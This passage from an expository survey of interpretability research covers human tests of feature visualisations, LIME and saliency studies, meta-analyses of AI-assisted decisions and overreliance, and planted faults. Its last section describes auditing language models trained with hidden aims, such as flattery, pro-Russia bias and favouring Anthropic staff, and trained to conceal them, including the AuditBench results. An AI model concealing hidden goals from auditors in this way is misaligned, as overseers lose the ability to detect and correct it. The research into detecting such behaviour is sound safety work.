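The unit that computes $t^{20}$ barely responds to inputs unless they are very close to the peak. Units in real networks don't have such simple formulas, so researchers have tested how well people can predict a unit's activation after seeing its visualisations.

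### Picking the photograph that activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used Inception V1, an older image network that much feature visualisation research relies on. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. These images were either synthetic, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or real photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

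| What participants saw | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak examples (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| The same, in a second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong example only (second experiment) | 65% | 73% |

The synthetic images helped, since people who saw no examples did little better than chance. But real photographs, which the researchers included only as a baseline, helped more. People were also more confident with the photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts on image networks did no better than beginners. Choosing units that looked especially easy to interpret made no significant difference.

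Real photographs may seem to have an unfair advantage here, because the two photographs in the question were also real. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how a network treats real inputs, which is a fair answer for anyone interested in ordinary photographs. They also designed the test to get the best possible performance, and note that accuracy might be lower with less extreme photographs.

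### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is hidden

Olah and colleagues had argued that a search isolates what activates a unit. If so, people who have seen a visualisation should be good at predicting how covering part of a photograph affects the unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), with 50 online participants for each kind of example image.

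The researchers took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, with a square patch covering a different part of each copy. In one copy the patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

People who had seen visualisations were right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had seen no examples. If people who didn't know the answer guessed with a 50% chance of being right, they knew it in 34% of trials with visualisations and in 20% without. Real photographs gave about the same accuracy as visualisations, and so did a mixture of the two. Visualisations therefore gave people no measurable advantage over real photographs in working out what causes a unit to respond.

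The visualisations also added little to common sense. Always picking the copy in which the main object was still visible would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. However, a square patch is a crude tool because it may cover only part of what activates a unit, and people did better when the two patches had very different effects.

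### Photographs just below the top

The photographs in these experiments came from the extremes of each unit's range. The most direct evidence about less extreme photographs comes from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They repeated the photograph-picking test on nine image networks with more than 1,900 participants, mainly to find out whether larger models had become easier to interpret.

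The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. Neither made a practical difference to how often people were right. With real example photographs, they were right about 80% of the time for every network, though they did slightly worse on the newest designs than on Inception V1. Visualisations helped less than real photographs wherever the researchers compared the two. This held even for a network trained to resist adversarial examples, although visualisations helped more there than for the ordinary version of the same network.

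The researchers then made the test slightly harder for two of the networks by keeping the same example images but taking the photographs in the question from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Such photographs still activate the unit more than about 99% of photographs do, but accuracy with visualisations fell close to chance. Accuracy with real examples also dropped sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

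Testing a picture of a unit's peak response against ordinary inputs might be unfair if the unit responds to one thing at its peak and something else at lower levels. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because a unit that responded strongly to dogs and moderately to cars could also produce a smooth hump. But if units do behave like that, a picture of the peak is a poor guide to their ordinary behaviour anyway.

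### How much of the score comes from elimination

The same few researchers worked on most of these tests, but another group has also examined the method. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that participants were partly answering by elimination. If all the weak examples show corn, for instance, a participant can reject a photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to.

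To check, they replaced the strong examples with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what activates it. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another. Elimination therefore inflates the scores by different amounts for different networks. In the 2023 study, the first network scored slightly higher than the second, 83% to 80%, but the second scores higher when these baselines are subtracted.

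In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, real photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did, even when participants saw one strong example and no weak ones. Eliminating answers by comparison with weak examples therefore can't fully explain the advantage of real photographs.

Colin and colleagues designed a test without this shortcut. Participants saw a visualisation of a feature, nine real photographs that strongly activated it, and heat maps of where it was active in each. They then clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance, the typical score was 86 for an ordinary image classifier and between 71 and 80 for four more recent general-purpose models of similar size. A model's performance on other tasks didn't predict how readable its features were.

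The recent model DINOv2 had the lowest score on this test. In a companion test, people described features in words and were more confident about DINOv2's features than about any other model's. However, people saw the visualisations and the real photographs together, so these results don't show how much the visualisations contributed.

### Whether a synthetic cat takes the same route as a real one

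People may fail to predict how a unit responds because they misread a good visualisation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, avoided this problem by comparing activations inside the network. They reasoned that if a visualisation of the class "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do.

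They tested this on class visualisations for Inception V1, made with Olah and colleagues' method. For each layer, they calculated how closely the activations for two images were correlated, then put the result on a scale:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its class, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average between photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. Suppose the correlation is 0.50 between two cat photographs, 0.20 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.23 between a cat visualisation and a cat photograph. The similarity is then 0.1. A visualisation would get 1 if the network processed it like a real cat photograph, and 0 if the network processed it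 like an unrelated photograph.

In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a cat visualisation was about as different from cat photographs as photographs of aeroplanes or pizza were. The similarity rose in the last third, but some convergence there is unsurprising because the search optimised for a high class score at the end of the network.

The low similarity scores suggest that the search often found images that reach a high class score through different processing from that of real photographs. Some difference could be a good sign, because cat photographs often include sofas and carpets, and a visualisation that left these out would match the photographs less well. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that low-level details such as colour may differ. But a picture that contained the cat's ears and paws and lacked only the sofa should still be more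 like a cat photograph than a picture of an aeroplane is.

The result covers one network and one method, and only the units for whole classes. Hidden units could behave differently, but the same check is harder to run on them because nobody knows in advance which photographs they should respond to. Passing the check would not prove a visualisation trustworthy, since two images can produce similar activations and still mislead people about what the unit does.

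Geirhos and colleagues also found that someone who can alter a network can change its visualisations almost at will while barely affecting how it treats real photographs.

### What the peak can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues then asked what anyone could work out from a perfect visualisation. In their theorem, the user knows a function's lowest and highest outputs, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and an input that produces each. The user then has to predict the output for some other input.

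A user can always guess halfway between the two outputs, and the guess will be wrong by at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The theorem shows that for many kinds of function, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller maximum error than this. For any method, some other function of the same kind has the same peak and minimum, and the method's largest error on that function is at least this big. The reasoning resembles that of the impossibility theorem for attributions, where models that behave differently could produce the same scores.

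| What the user knows about the function | Can the user reliably estimate its output? | Can the user tell whether the output is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained in the usual way | No | No |
| It never falls as an input rises | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upwards like a bowl) | No | No |
| How steep it can be | No | Only if the limit is low |
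| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The functions $t$ and $t^{20}$ are both convex and always rising, but at $t = 0.9$ the first is close to its maximum and the second is close to its minimum, so knowing that a function has these properties doesn't help. A known limit on the slope can help. If the slope never exceeded 1, only $t$ could get from 0 to 1 between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$. But a limit of 20 would allow both functions, since $t^{20}$ has a slope of 20 at its peak.

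More surprisingly, the guarantee fails for a weighted sum of two inputs. If each input ranges from 0 to 1, $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ both have their minimum at $(0, 0)$ and their maximum at $(1, 1)$. At $(1, 0)$, however, they give 0.9 and 0.1.

For a weighted sum, this depends on how the search limits its inputs. For the unit $3x_1 + 4x_2$ from earlier, the search limited the overall length of the input, so the visualisation $(0.6, 0.8)$ showed the relative weights. The theorem limits each input separately, as an image file does with each pixel, so a weighted sum peaks at a corner of the allowed range, and many different sets of weights peak at the same corner. For a deep network, the peak would not describe the rest of the function under either kind of limit.

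The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that predictions usually fail. Trained networks might mostly be well-behaved functions whose peaks are informative. The human tests give this some support, because people who saw visualisations beat chance on extreme photographs. But their accuracy fell close to chance on only slightly less extreme ones. That would happen if many units were more like $t^{20}$ than $t$, or if people couldn't read the visualisations well enough.

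The theorem also assumes that the user has only the two extremes. An investigator who can still query the model could tell $t$ from $t^{20}$ with one query at $t = 0.9$.

### Using visualisations to explore

Geirhos and colleagues think researchers should still use visualisations to explore a network, but not to confirm what a unit does, and should always look at dataset examples as well. Olah and colleagues had also recommended combining visualisations with other methods.

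This advice fits the evidence well. The dumbbell visualisations were useful as the source of an idea to test. The human tests instead measured how well people can predict a unit's responses from visualisations alone. Their results do suggest choosing real examples carefully, because the nine strongest photographs are also extremes, and people who relied on them had trouble with photographs at the 99th percentile. Examples from across the unit's whole range would give a better idea of its ordinary behaviour.

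### Pictures that stay closer to real ones

Newer methods are designed to make visualisations that the network processes more like real photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) starts with 50 reference images, which are photographs of a class or patches that strongly activate a hidden neuron. Instead of maximising the activation, it adjusts a new image until its activations in several layers are distributed similarly to those of the reference images. This discourages repeated patterns, such as dozens of eyes, because they would produce far more high activations than a real photograph does. For hidden neurons, the method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the neuron's response, so grass behind a bird is less likely to appear in a picture of its beak.

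Görgün and colleagues made pictures of ImageNet classes for ResNet-50, another widely used image network, and checked whether networks could recognise them:

| Method | ResNet-50 recognises the class | A separate network, CLIP, recognises the class |
|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues' wave-based method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | Not reported | 69.1% |

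ResNet-50 usually assigned pictures made with the older methods to the wrong class. VITAL's pictures scored nearly as well as real photographs on CLIP, a model VITAL hadn't used to make them.

VITAL also did better in a small version of the occlusion test. For nine hidden neurons, 42 participants were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the wave-based method. Even the oldest method scored far above the 67% of the 2021 experiment, so the trials were probably much easier, and the two sets of results aren't comparable. The reported comparison also leaves out real photographs, which are the hardest alternative to beat.

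Görgün and colleagues don't report running the layer-by-layer check. VITAL would probably do well on it because the method trains the picture to match the activations of real images, so a good score would be less impressive than it looks. Building the picture from the activations of dataset examples also gives up some of the independence from those examples that made visualisation attractive, and makes the method less likely to find something that no example contains.

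One newer method has run a version of the check and passed. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a real photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \bigl[a(x) - \lambda\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert\bigr]$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation and $h(x)$ stands for the activations in an early layer. The penalty keeps the network's early processing of the new image close to its processing of the photograph. The search exaggerates whatever in the photograph already activates the unit.

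For 50 classes, the method altered 1,751 photographs that Inception V1 had classified correctly, raising the score of the correct class. On average, the altered images were more like other photographs of their class, layer by layer, than those photographs were like one another. The researchers left out each image's similarity to its own starting photograph, which would have inflated the result. Without the penalty, even images that started from photographs drifted towards the unnatural routes of ordinary visualisations.

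The method passed with a search that began at a correctly classified photograph of the class and stayed near it, so the result is only a local explanation of what the unit responds to in that photograph. The method's success doesn't show that an image made from noise to represent the unit in general can pass.

The search can also add features that the network hadn't detected in the original photograph. When the target was "school bus" and the photograph showed an iguana, the search added bus-like features to the iguana. *Feature Accentuation* therefore recommends hiding the changes in any part of the photograph that an attribution method rates as unimportant to the unit.

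Researchers tested people on cases where the usual examples are least helpful, using image patches that strongly activated a unit but that the network represented very differently from the unit's top dataset example. Participants picked which of two similar patches would also activate the unit. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with the top dataset example and 58.4% with the altered image. The altered image's lead was small but statistically significant.

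## Do these explanations help people?

The tests of visualisations measured how well people could predict one unit's activation. People who use LIME or Shapley values usually care about a whole model. An explanation could help them predict what the model will do with a new input, notice a fault in the model, or make better decisions with its advice. An explanation that helps with one of these may not help with the others. For example, a doctor might predict perfectly which X-rays a model will flag and still not know which flags are wrong.

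Researchers have most often studied whether explanations help people make decisions, with thousands of participants. A few careful experiments test whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. There is very little evidence on whether explanations help people notice faults that nobody has warned them about.

### Predicting the model's output

Students in the 2018 study of anchors could skip cases they felt unsure about, but Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required their participants to answer every question. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

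In one test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the other test, they saw an input, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the questions so that students couldn't do well just by guessing the true label.

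Before seeing the explanations, students answered correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. The table shows the change in percentage points after they saw the explanations.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| The most similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Step-by-step edits that reverse the prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 |
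| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on census records was statistically significant, and it would not remain so after a strict correction for ten comparisons. But the margins of error were about ±9 to ±13 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Showing a similar case also helped significantly in the edited-input test, by 9.5 points across both kinds of data.

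In one failure, the explanations lacked the information students needed to predict how an edit would change the model's output. The model had rated a review positive that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". When an edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", the prediction became negative. After seeing the explanations, students got only 7 of 13 answers right. The anchor was the word "bittersweet", which gives no information about what the model predicts once that word is gone. LIME's five words included all three that changed, but their weights were below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91, so a student who trusted them would have expected the prediction to stay the same.

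Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on how well it showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings went with more correct answers. The combined explanation was among the best rated but had no clear effect on the students' accuracy.

People may also fail to use all the information in an explanation. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the students with a trained algorithm, which reached 94.2% accuracy after 16 examples with LIME's explanations, while people had reached 81.9%. But the algorithm had an advantage, because it received an explanation of each input it had to predict, whereas the students in Hase and Bansal's corresponding test had explanations only for the examples they studied beforehand.

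Disappointing results like these could mean that the explanations were wrong or that people couldn't use them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by simulating the AI, so that they knew the correct explanation. They generated wavy lines of 200 points, each with a peak or a valley 30 points long at a random position. The simulated AI put lines with the peak in class A and lines with the valley in class B. Other bumps were about as large, so people needed a heat map to find the one that determined the class.

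Baer and colleagues randomly assigned the 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to four groups. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 without. One group saw heat maps that marked the peak or valley correctly, and the other three saw maps shifted so that only part of the marked region covered it.

| Overlap with the correct region | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who named the right pattern |
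|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than with correct heat maps. The result for 85% was inconclusive. Of the 51 people with correct heat maps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others did little better than chance. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15 right.

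A correct heat map was therefore not enough for many people. It marked where the important pattern was, but participants still had to work out that a peak meant A and a valley meant B. Rudin's saliency maps for a husky and a flute also showed where the important areas were without showing what they meant. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 55% overlap, where accuracy was close to guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with correct heat maps.

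The experiment had no group without heat maps, so it can't show whether a badly placed one is worse than none. It also used no real model or explanation method, and an overlap of 85% doesn't correspond to any particular fidelity score for LIME. It does show that making explanations more correct can help people predict a model, at least on a task where they have no other basis for their predictions.

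### Noticing a fault without a warning

After seeing LIME's explanations, nearly all the students in the husky and wolf study named snow as a possible feature, which suggests that explanations are good at exposing faults. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations still expose faults when users don't know what to look for.

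The researchers trained image classifiers to rely on a cue that had nothing to do with the task, such as a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images and calculated

$$P(\text{model predicts class } j \text{ with the cue} \mid \text{it did not predict } j \text{ without it})$$

where $j$ is the class that had carried the cue in training. If adding a tag to 100 photographs of other breeds makes the model label 90 of them "beagle", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

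They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). A random half of the design included an explicit warning about possible irrelevant cues. Some participants saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad saliency maps, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or scores from TCAV, a white-box method that measures how much a concept chosen by the investigator affects a class. These are the median recommendations:

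| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, because participants never clearly rejected the faulty model. That is a demanding standard, and all three kinds of explanation did lower the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. The paper marks these results as statistically significant. But 3 is only the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3. Even with a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty model.

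The husky and wolf study set an easier task. Snow is visible and easy to name, the students saw two of the classifier's mistakes, and nearly half of them had named snow before they saw any explanation. An engineer who receives a finished model may have none of these clues. If a model estimates bone age partly from a hospital's tag on the X-ray, a saliency map can't highlight the tag on an X-ray that doesn't have one. The engineer has to pick a tagged image and realise that the tag matters. The two studies also tested different methods, so Adebayo and colleagues' user study isn't direct evidence against LIME.

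In automatic tests, they also compared saliency maps and similar attributions with an ideal map that marked only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. The attributions scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, when models relied on a tag on hand X-rays, but only 0.13 to 0.21 when the cue was a blurred background. The methods also highlighted tags that the model ignored. On dog photographs, they scored 0.73 to 0.81 for models that ignored the tag and 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on it, so someone who saw the tag highlighted couldn't safely conclude that the model was using it.

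Querying the model directly would have shown whether it relied on the tag. The researchers identified their faulty models this way, by adding the tag and checking whether the prediction changed. But this test also requires someone to suspect the tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues after all. But its evidence comes from an automatic measure, so it is still unclear whether people would notice those cues.

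### Making decisions with a model's advice

Explanations are supposed to help people accept a model's good advice and reject its bad advice. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's wrong output or handing over a decision that the person should have kept (*Show me the evidence*, 2026).

Measuring only accuracy can miss overreliance, which means accepting the model's advice when it is wrong. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right about 80. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 60 of the 80 correct answers and overrules 10 of the 20 wrong ones, getting 70 cases right. With explanations, the doctor accepts 70 correct answers but overrules only 5 wrong ones, getting 75 right. Accuracy has risen, but the doctor now catches half as many of the model's mistakes. The doctor would have got 80 right by always following the model.

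Several experiments have found this kind of general increase in acceptance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites one in which people took explanations as "a general signal of competence" instead of judging what each one said. Baer and colleagues cite others in which explanations increased reliance whether or not the AI was right, but also some in which explanations reduced overreliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI partners and found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The content of an explanation can therefore matter, and explanations do not all affect people in the same direction.

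The evidence on accuracy is more consistent. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks, from 27 articles. To compare studies that used different tasks, Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference:

$$g \approx \frac{\text{average accuracy with explanations} - \text{average accuracy without}}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy}}$$

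If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, a $g$ of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points, for example from 70% to 70.9%.

| Comparison | Average effect ($g$) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI advice with explanations, against the advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
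| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

The first row mostly reflects the value of the advice itself. The second row compares advice plus an explanation with advice alone, so it shows what explanations add. That gain is small, and in the better studies it is even smaller and could be zero. The comparisons in the second row involved 7,706 participants, and leaving out any single study hardly changed the average.

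The type of explanation made no significant difference either. The average effect was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The result for counterfactuals doesn't contradict the case for giving them to refused loan applicants, who want to know what would have changed the bank's decision. Participants in these studies were trying to make a correct decision themselves.

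Haag's analysis covers accuracy in classification, not the time people took, what they learned or how often they accepted wrong advice. It also leaves out studies in which people predicted the model's output, so it doesn't show whether explanations help people do that.

The most recent meta-analysis of people working with AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) covers only generative AI. AI agents find the studies, extract the results and update the analysis as new papers appear. The October 2026 run included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone ($g = -0.35$), like the doctor in the example above.

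The gain over people alone was larger in studies where the AI gave an explanation. The explanations may not have caused this, because the studies with and without them also differed in other ways, such as their tasks and how good the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. Haag's comparison with AI advice alone is a better test of what the explanation adds.

### Different displays and different users

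Some explanations can help even when the average benefit is small. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by another team, also called Chen and colleagues, in which non-experts worked on census records and on text. Showing them the two most similar cases improved their overall performance in both tasks. Highlighting important features did not, and on the census records, people shown highlights did worse than the comparison group.

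Explanations can also point people to something they can check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that linked a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis behind them. With citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate in one experiment and incorrect claims as less accurate in another. Explanations are meant to have both effects, but a citation supports a claim without describing how the model came to make it.

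The timing and scope of an explanation may also matter. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively. Most studies of decisions test local explanations that come with each piece of advice, and their results may not apply to a global explanation that people read beforehand.

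Developers use explanations differently from doctors and loan officers. A loan officer may have to decide after seeing one explanation, whereas a developer can investigate it by querying the model on altered inputs and searching the training data, then retrain the model. A false alarm wastes some of the developer's time, but it could lead a loan officer to reject an applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier relied on message headers, a kind of fault that a developer could confirm and fix within a day.

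Few controlled studies test whether explanations help developers debug models. Haag excluded explanations meant for developers' own diagnosis of models, and only 51 of Adebayo and colleagues' 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, about 53% of them for debugging. Of all respondents, 44% said the methods had helped significantly and another 32% said moderately. People who found the methods useful may have been more likely to answer, and Hase and Bansal's results with students show that liking an explanation is poor evidence of having learned from it. In the survey, 44% of respondents also said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

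### Asking what an explanation is for

Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, think these problems all arise because researchers keep inventing methods before deciding what the explanations should achieve. To measure this, they had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. It classified 77% as proposing a new method, but only 11% as including a user study and 11% as formally defining what they meant by an explanation. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88%, so these figures are approximate.

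Some researchers want each paper on explanation methods to define the problem it addresses, including who needs the explanation and why. LIME, for example, gives users no guidance on which neighbourhood width suits their question, whereas counterfactual explanations have a clearly stated goal.

The next step is to decide which properties of an explanation matter for that purpose. Faithfulness is usually necessary but not sufficient. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist has already found the lesion, the map adds no information about the diagnosis or what to do next.

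They also want researchers to check that automatic scores predict how well people do at a real task. Baer and colleagues' experiment is a small example, and it found that a more correct explanation doesn't always produce a measurable improvement. Finally, an explanation meant to support action should come with a way to act. A developer may be able to change the training data, for instance, while a doctor can only accept or overrule the prediction. In the survey, 38% of respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their work.

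Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods meant to help users, not research into a model's internals aimed at understanding deep learning, and they don't propose a pause in developing methods. They also answer the objection that theory can come later, as it did for neural networks. They argue that developers of neural networks could see progress without a theory because predictions on shared tests kept getting more accurate, but that explanation research has no equivalent measure.

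The reply is persuasive for decision support, where years of new methods have produced an average gain close to zero over advice alone. It is less persuasive for debugging, because a developer who finds a suspicious feature can remove it, retrain the model and measure whether it improves on new data, even without an agreed definition of an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with their religion classifiers.

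## Does access to a model's internals find more than questions from outside?

When an auditor searches a model for hidden behaviour and finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the tools may have missed something. To remove this ambiguity, researchers train a model to have a known flaw, give it to investigators with different tools, and count how many find the flaw. They call such a model a "model organism", after the animals biologists use to study disease.

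The arguments for examining models' internals rested largely on what black-box tests could miss. Researchers can plant flaws in a model and measure how much access to its internals helps an auditor find them, but the results so far conflict.

### Planted faults in image models

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in an image classifier, each linking a trigger in a photograph to an unrelated label.

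| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley emoji produces "bullfrog" | 95.8% |
| A texture applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin produces "ice cream" | 100% |
| An object that is naturally in the photograph | A fork produces "cicada" | 30.8% |

Some faults appeared only with a combination, such as a strawberry pasted onto a photograph of a red wolf, which the classifier labelled "goose". The classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an accuracy test would have given little sign of the faults.

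The researchers tested 16 attribution methods under generous conditions. They gave each method a photograph that already contained a pasted trigger and compared the method's map with the trigger's true position. Most methods struggled to outperform an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a photograph without using the classifier.

Visualisation tools had to reveal the trigger without any photograph that contained it. Casper and colleagues tested nine, two of them new. For each fault, they generated 100 pictures with each tool and kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own measure. They asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people saw each tool's pictures, and another 100 saw the pictures from all nine. No single tool enabled people to choose correctly more than 50% of the time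 overall, and none helped them identify the textures.

Olah and colleagues' wave-based visualisation was among the worst. Most of the best tools came from research on adversarial attacks. These tools search for a patch that changes the label when pasted onto other photographs. Several of the planted triggers worked in a similar way.

Pictures made to activate the ten hidden neurons that most raised the wrong label's score were less useful than pictures made to maximise that score directly. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network detects a trigger through many neurons together, and that each of these neurons also responds to unrelated features.

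Real debugging would be harder than this test, because the researchers aimed every tool at the label that the fault produced, which an investigator wouldn't normally know. Planted faults also tend to be unusually strong associations.

In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained pairs of image networks that performed almost identically on harmless data, with a harmful behaviour hidden in one network of each pair. Investigators who used adversarial attacks picked the compromised network every time, but they had hints from the other team. Investigators also needed hints to audit language models effectively.

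### Four teams and one hidden aim

In 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim was to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Three teams succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., *AuditBench*, 2026). Some of the successful work used sparse autoencoders. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026), teams identified the aim by inspecting which features were active.

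The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth had only black-box access. Searching the training data for suspicious documents doesn't require reading any activations, so the result shows that more access helped, but not how much of the help came from the internals. Differences in skill or luck could also have mattered, since only one team had black-box access.

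A game like this is hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't play again. Researchers have since replaced the teams with AI agents, which can investigate many models from scratch.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, the researchers made four versions by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

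Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour by training the model on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. Many of these models then revealed the behaviour when questioned. The reported rates were about 9% of test prompts after training on conversations and 51% after training on documents. Further training on replies rewritten so they did not reveal the behaviour reduced these rates. A stronger version, called KTO, also used the revealing replies as examples of what not to write, and lowered the rates to about 1% and 2%.

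The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under study, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. They ran each configuration 16 times on every model.

Three of the black-box tools changed the format of the conversation. With text completion, the agent gave the model the beginning of a text to continue, with no chat format. With user sampling, the model wrote the user's side of a conversation. With prefilling, the agent supplied the first words of the model's reply. The researchers tested each tool in a simple form, in which the agent wrote its own prompts, and an assisted form, in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results to the agent.

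| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Internal access? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, simple form | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, assisted form | No | 51.6% |
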